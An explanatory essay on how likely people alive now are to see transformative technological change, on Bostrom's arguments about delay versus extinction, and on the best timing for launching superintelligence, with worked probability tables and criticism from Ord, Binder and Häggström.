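Someone aged 30 in 2026 who lives to 2080 might reasonably expect to see a transformative change begin, but is much less likely to see technological maturity. If there is a 60% chance that the change begins by 2080, and a 20% chance that maturity follows by then if it does, the chance of seeing both is 0.6 × 0.2, or 12%.

| Chance the change begins by 2080 | 5% chance that maturity follows in time | 20% chance | 50% chance |
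|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.5% | 6% | 15% |
| 60% | 3% | 12% | 30% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 18% | 45% |

The two numbers are linked, because a change that begins in 2030 leaves 50 years to reach maturity by 2080, while one that begins in 2075 leaves only five. Suppose the change has a 1.7% chance of beginning each year, which adds up to about 60% by 2080, and that maturity always takes another 46 and a half years. To reach maturity by 2080, the change would then have to begin by the middle of 2033, which has a 12% chance of happening.

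If a forecaster mistakenly doubles the yearly chance that the change begins to 3.4%, the estimated chance that it begins by 2080 rises from 60% to 85%, and the estimated chance of witnessing maturity nearly doubles, from 12% to 23%. A bias towards early dates therefore exaggerates people's chance of seeing the end of the process proportionally more than their chance of seeing the start.

If the long reflection lasts for centuries and the 30-year-old dies in 2080, even 5% is too high an estimate of the chance that they live to see humanity reach its long-term potential in Ord's sense. A much longer life would change that. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates that people would live about another 1,400 years on average if medicine kept their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the 30-year-old received such treatment in 2060, they would have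 about an 80% chance of living to 2371, the date Jiang and colleagues give for Type I.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that nobody should put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs in our lifetime below about 1%, because technological forecasts have a poor record. That record is a good reason not to rule them out, since experts also failed to foresee when Dolly the sheep would be cloned. But forecasts of new inventions have more often been too early than too late, so the record doesn't support the enthusiasts' dates. People who hope these breakthroughs will let them escape death may also be tempted to believe an early date.

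### Delay and extinction in a billion-year future

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* is about what humanity loses by developing slowly. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, each second of delay in settling them would mean losing over ten trillion potential lives. A utilitarian, who wants as much total well-being as possible, might conclude that nothing matters more than speeding up technology.

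He concluded the opposite, because extinction would destroy far more value than delay would. Suppose a successful civilisation would last a billion years and be equally good throughout. A delay of 1,000 years would lose one millionth of the total value. Raising the chance of success from 99% to 100% would be worth a delay of 10 million years, because that is 1% of a billion. Raising it from 50% to 51% would be worth a delay of almost 20 million years, because one percentage point is a larger share of a 51% chance than of a 100% chance.

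From this impersonal point of view, which counts future people as much as present ones, it hardly matters whether a transformative change arrives in 2040 or 2060, because twenty years is one fifty-millionth of a billion-year future. A wrong forecast could still do great harm if it made the change more dangerous. For example, people may abandon safety research that needs fifteen years if they expect powerful AI in five, or not start it if they expect powerful AI in 2100.

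(People often use the phrase "astronomical waste" for the loss if humanity never expands. *Astronomical waste*, an online reference entry, recommends keeping it for the cost of delay, as in the original paper.)

The argument depends on giving lives in the distant future the same weight as present ones. At a discount rate of 1% a year, delaying a benefit by 1,000 years would reduce its value to about one twenty-thousandth of what it would be now. Bostrom replies that utilitarians generally reject such discounting for moral questions, and that his conclusion could still hold with some discounting.

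How long the future is likely to last also matters. If every century carried the one-in-six risk that Ord sees in this one, humanity would survive for another 600 years on average, and raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would be worth less than avoiding a ten-year delay. Ord hopes that humanity can make itself much safer once it gets through the present dangers. The enormous numbers in *Astronomical Waste* depend on something like that happening.

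Others doubt that people will ever be able to settle other stars. If there is only a 1% chance that it is possible, the expected losses from delay and from extinction both fall to a hundredth of their former size. Extinction is still far worse than delay, but neither outweighs present problems, such as poverty and disease, by as much as before.

### What people alive now would want

Twenty years make a big difference to anyone who might die in the meantime. Bostrom's 2026 paper looks at superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from the point of view of those already alive. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, with the same chance of dying each year. On that assumption, 39% of them would die before a change 20 years from now.

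His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. If all goes well, people live another 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With a probability *x* of disaster, launching increases life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. This threshold depends on the medicine. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would fall to 33%.

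People can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. In Bostrom's formula, the best time to stop waiting is when the harm from another year of ordinary deaths would equal the benefit of another year of safety work. In the table, the risk of disaster starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. The first three rows use his formula. The last uses a rule from *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) and assumes a 0.1% yearly risk of human extinction from other dangers.

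| Whose interests count | Risk at which they should stop waiting | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| An 80-year-old with 8 years left | 54% | None |
| The average person, with 40 years left | 19% | 9 years |
| A 30-year-old with 54 years left | 14% | 12 years |
| Humanity over the very long term | 0.9% | 38 years |

An old person who cares only about living longer should accept more than a 50% chance that everyone dies, while someone concerned with humanity's whole future should wait until the risk is below 1%. Binder was worried by a similar result, that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take larger risks than humanity should. Bostrom adds that the sick and the poor also have reason to want an early date, because they have less to lose.

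The results change when he drops some simplifying assumptions. If people care less about years in the distant future, they should usually wait longer, but if life afterwards would be much better as well as longer, they should wait less. He also thinks safety research will go fastest just after the technology exists, when researchers can test the real system. He therefore tends to favour developing it quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before using it widely. He warns that a badly run pause could become permanent, or push the work into secret programmes or less careful countries. He also says the models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

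In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He was 58 when he wrote this, so by the reasoning in the table he should be less patient than the average person, but he sees the race to superintelligence as a threat to his chances of reaching 65.

The 97% threshold has attracted particular criticism because an average can hide how unevenly gains and losses are distributed. If 97% of people died and the rest lived for a little over 1,400 years each, average life expectancy would rise slightly, but hardly anyone would call that an improvement. A rise in life expectancy alone therefore isn't enough to make a risk acceptable. Most people also wouldn't risk their lives on a coin toss to double the years they have left, as Bostrom acknowledges. For someone who considers 1,400 more years only twice as good as 40, the threshold falls from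 97% to 50%.

People also care about more than their own survival. A grandmother might gain from an early launch but prefer a late one for the sake of her grandchildren, and many people would hate for humanity to end even if they expected to die soon anyway. When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he said he had left out the impersonal point of view to keep the paper from getting longer, and that anyone choosing the best date overall would have to consider it.
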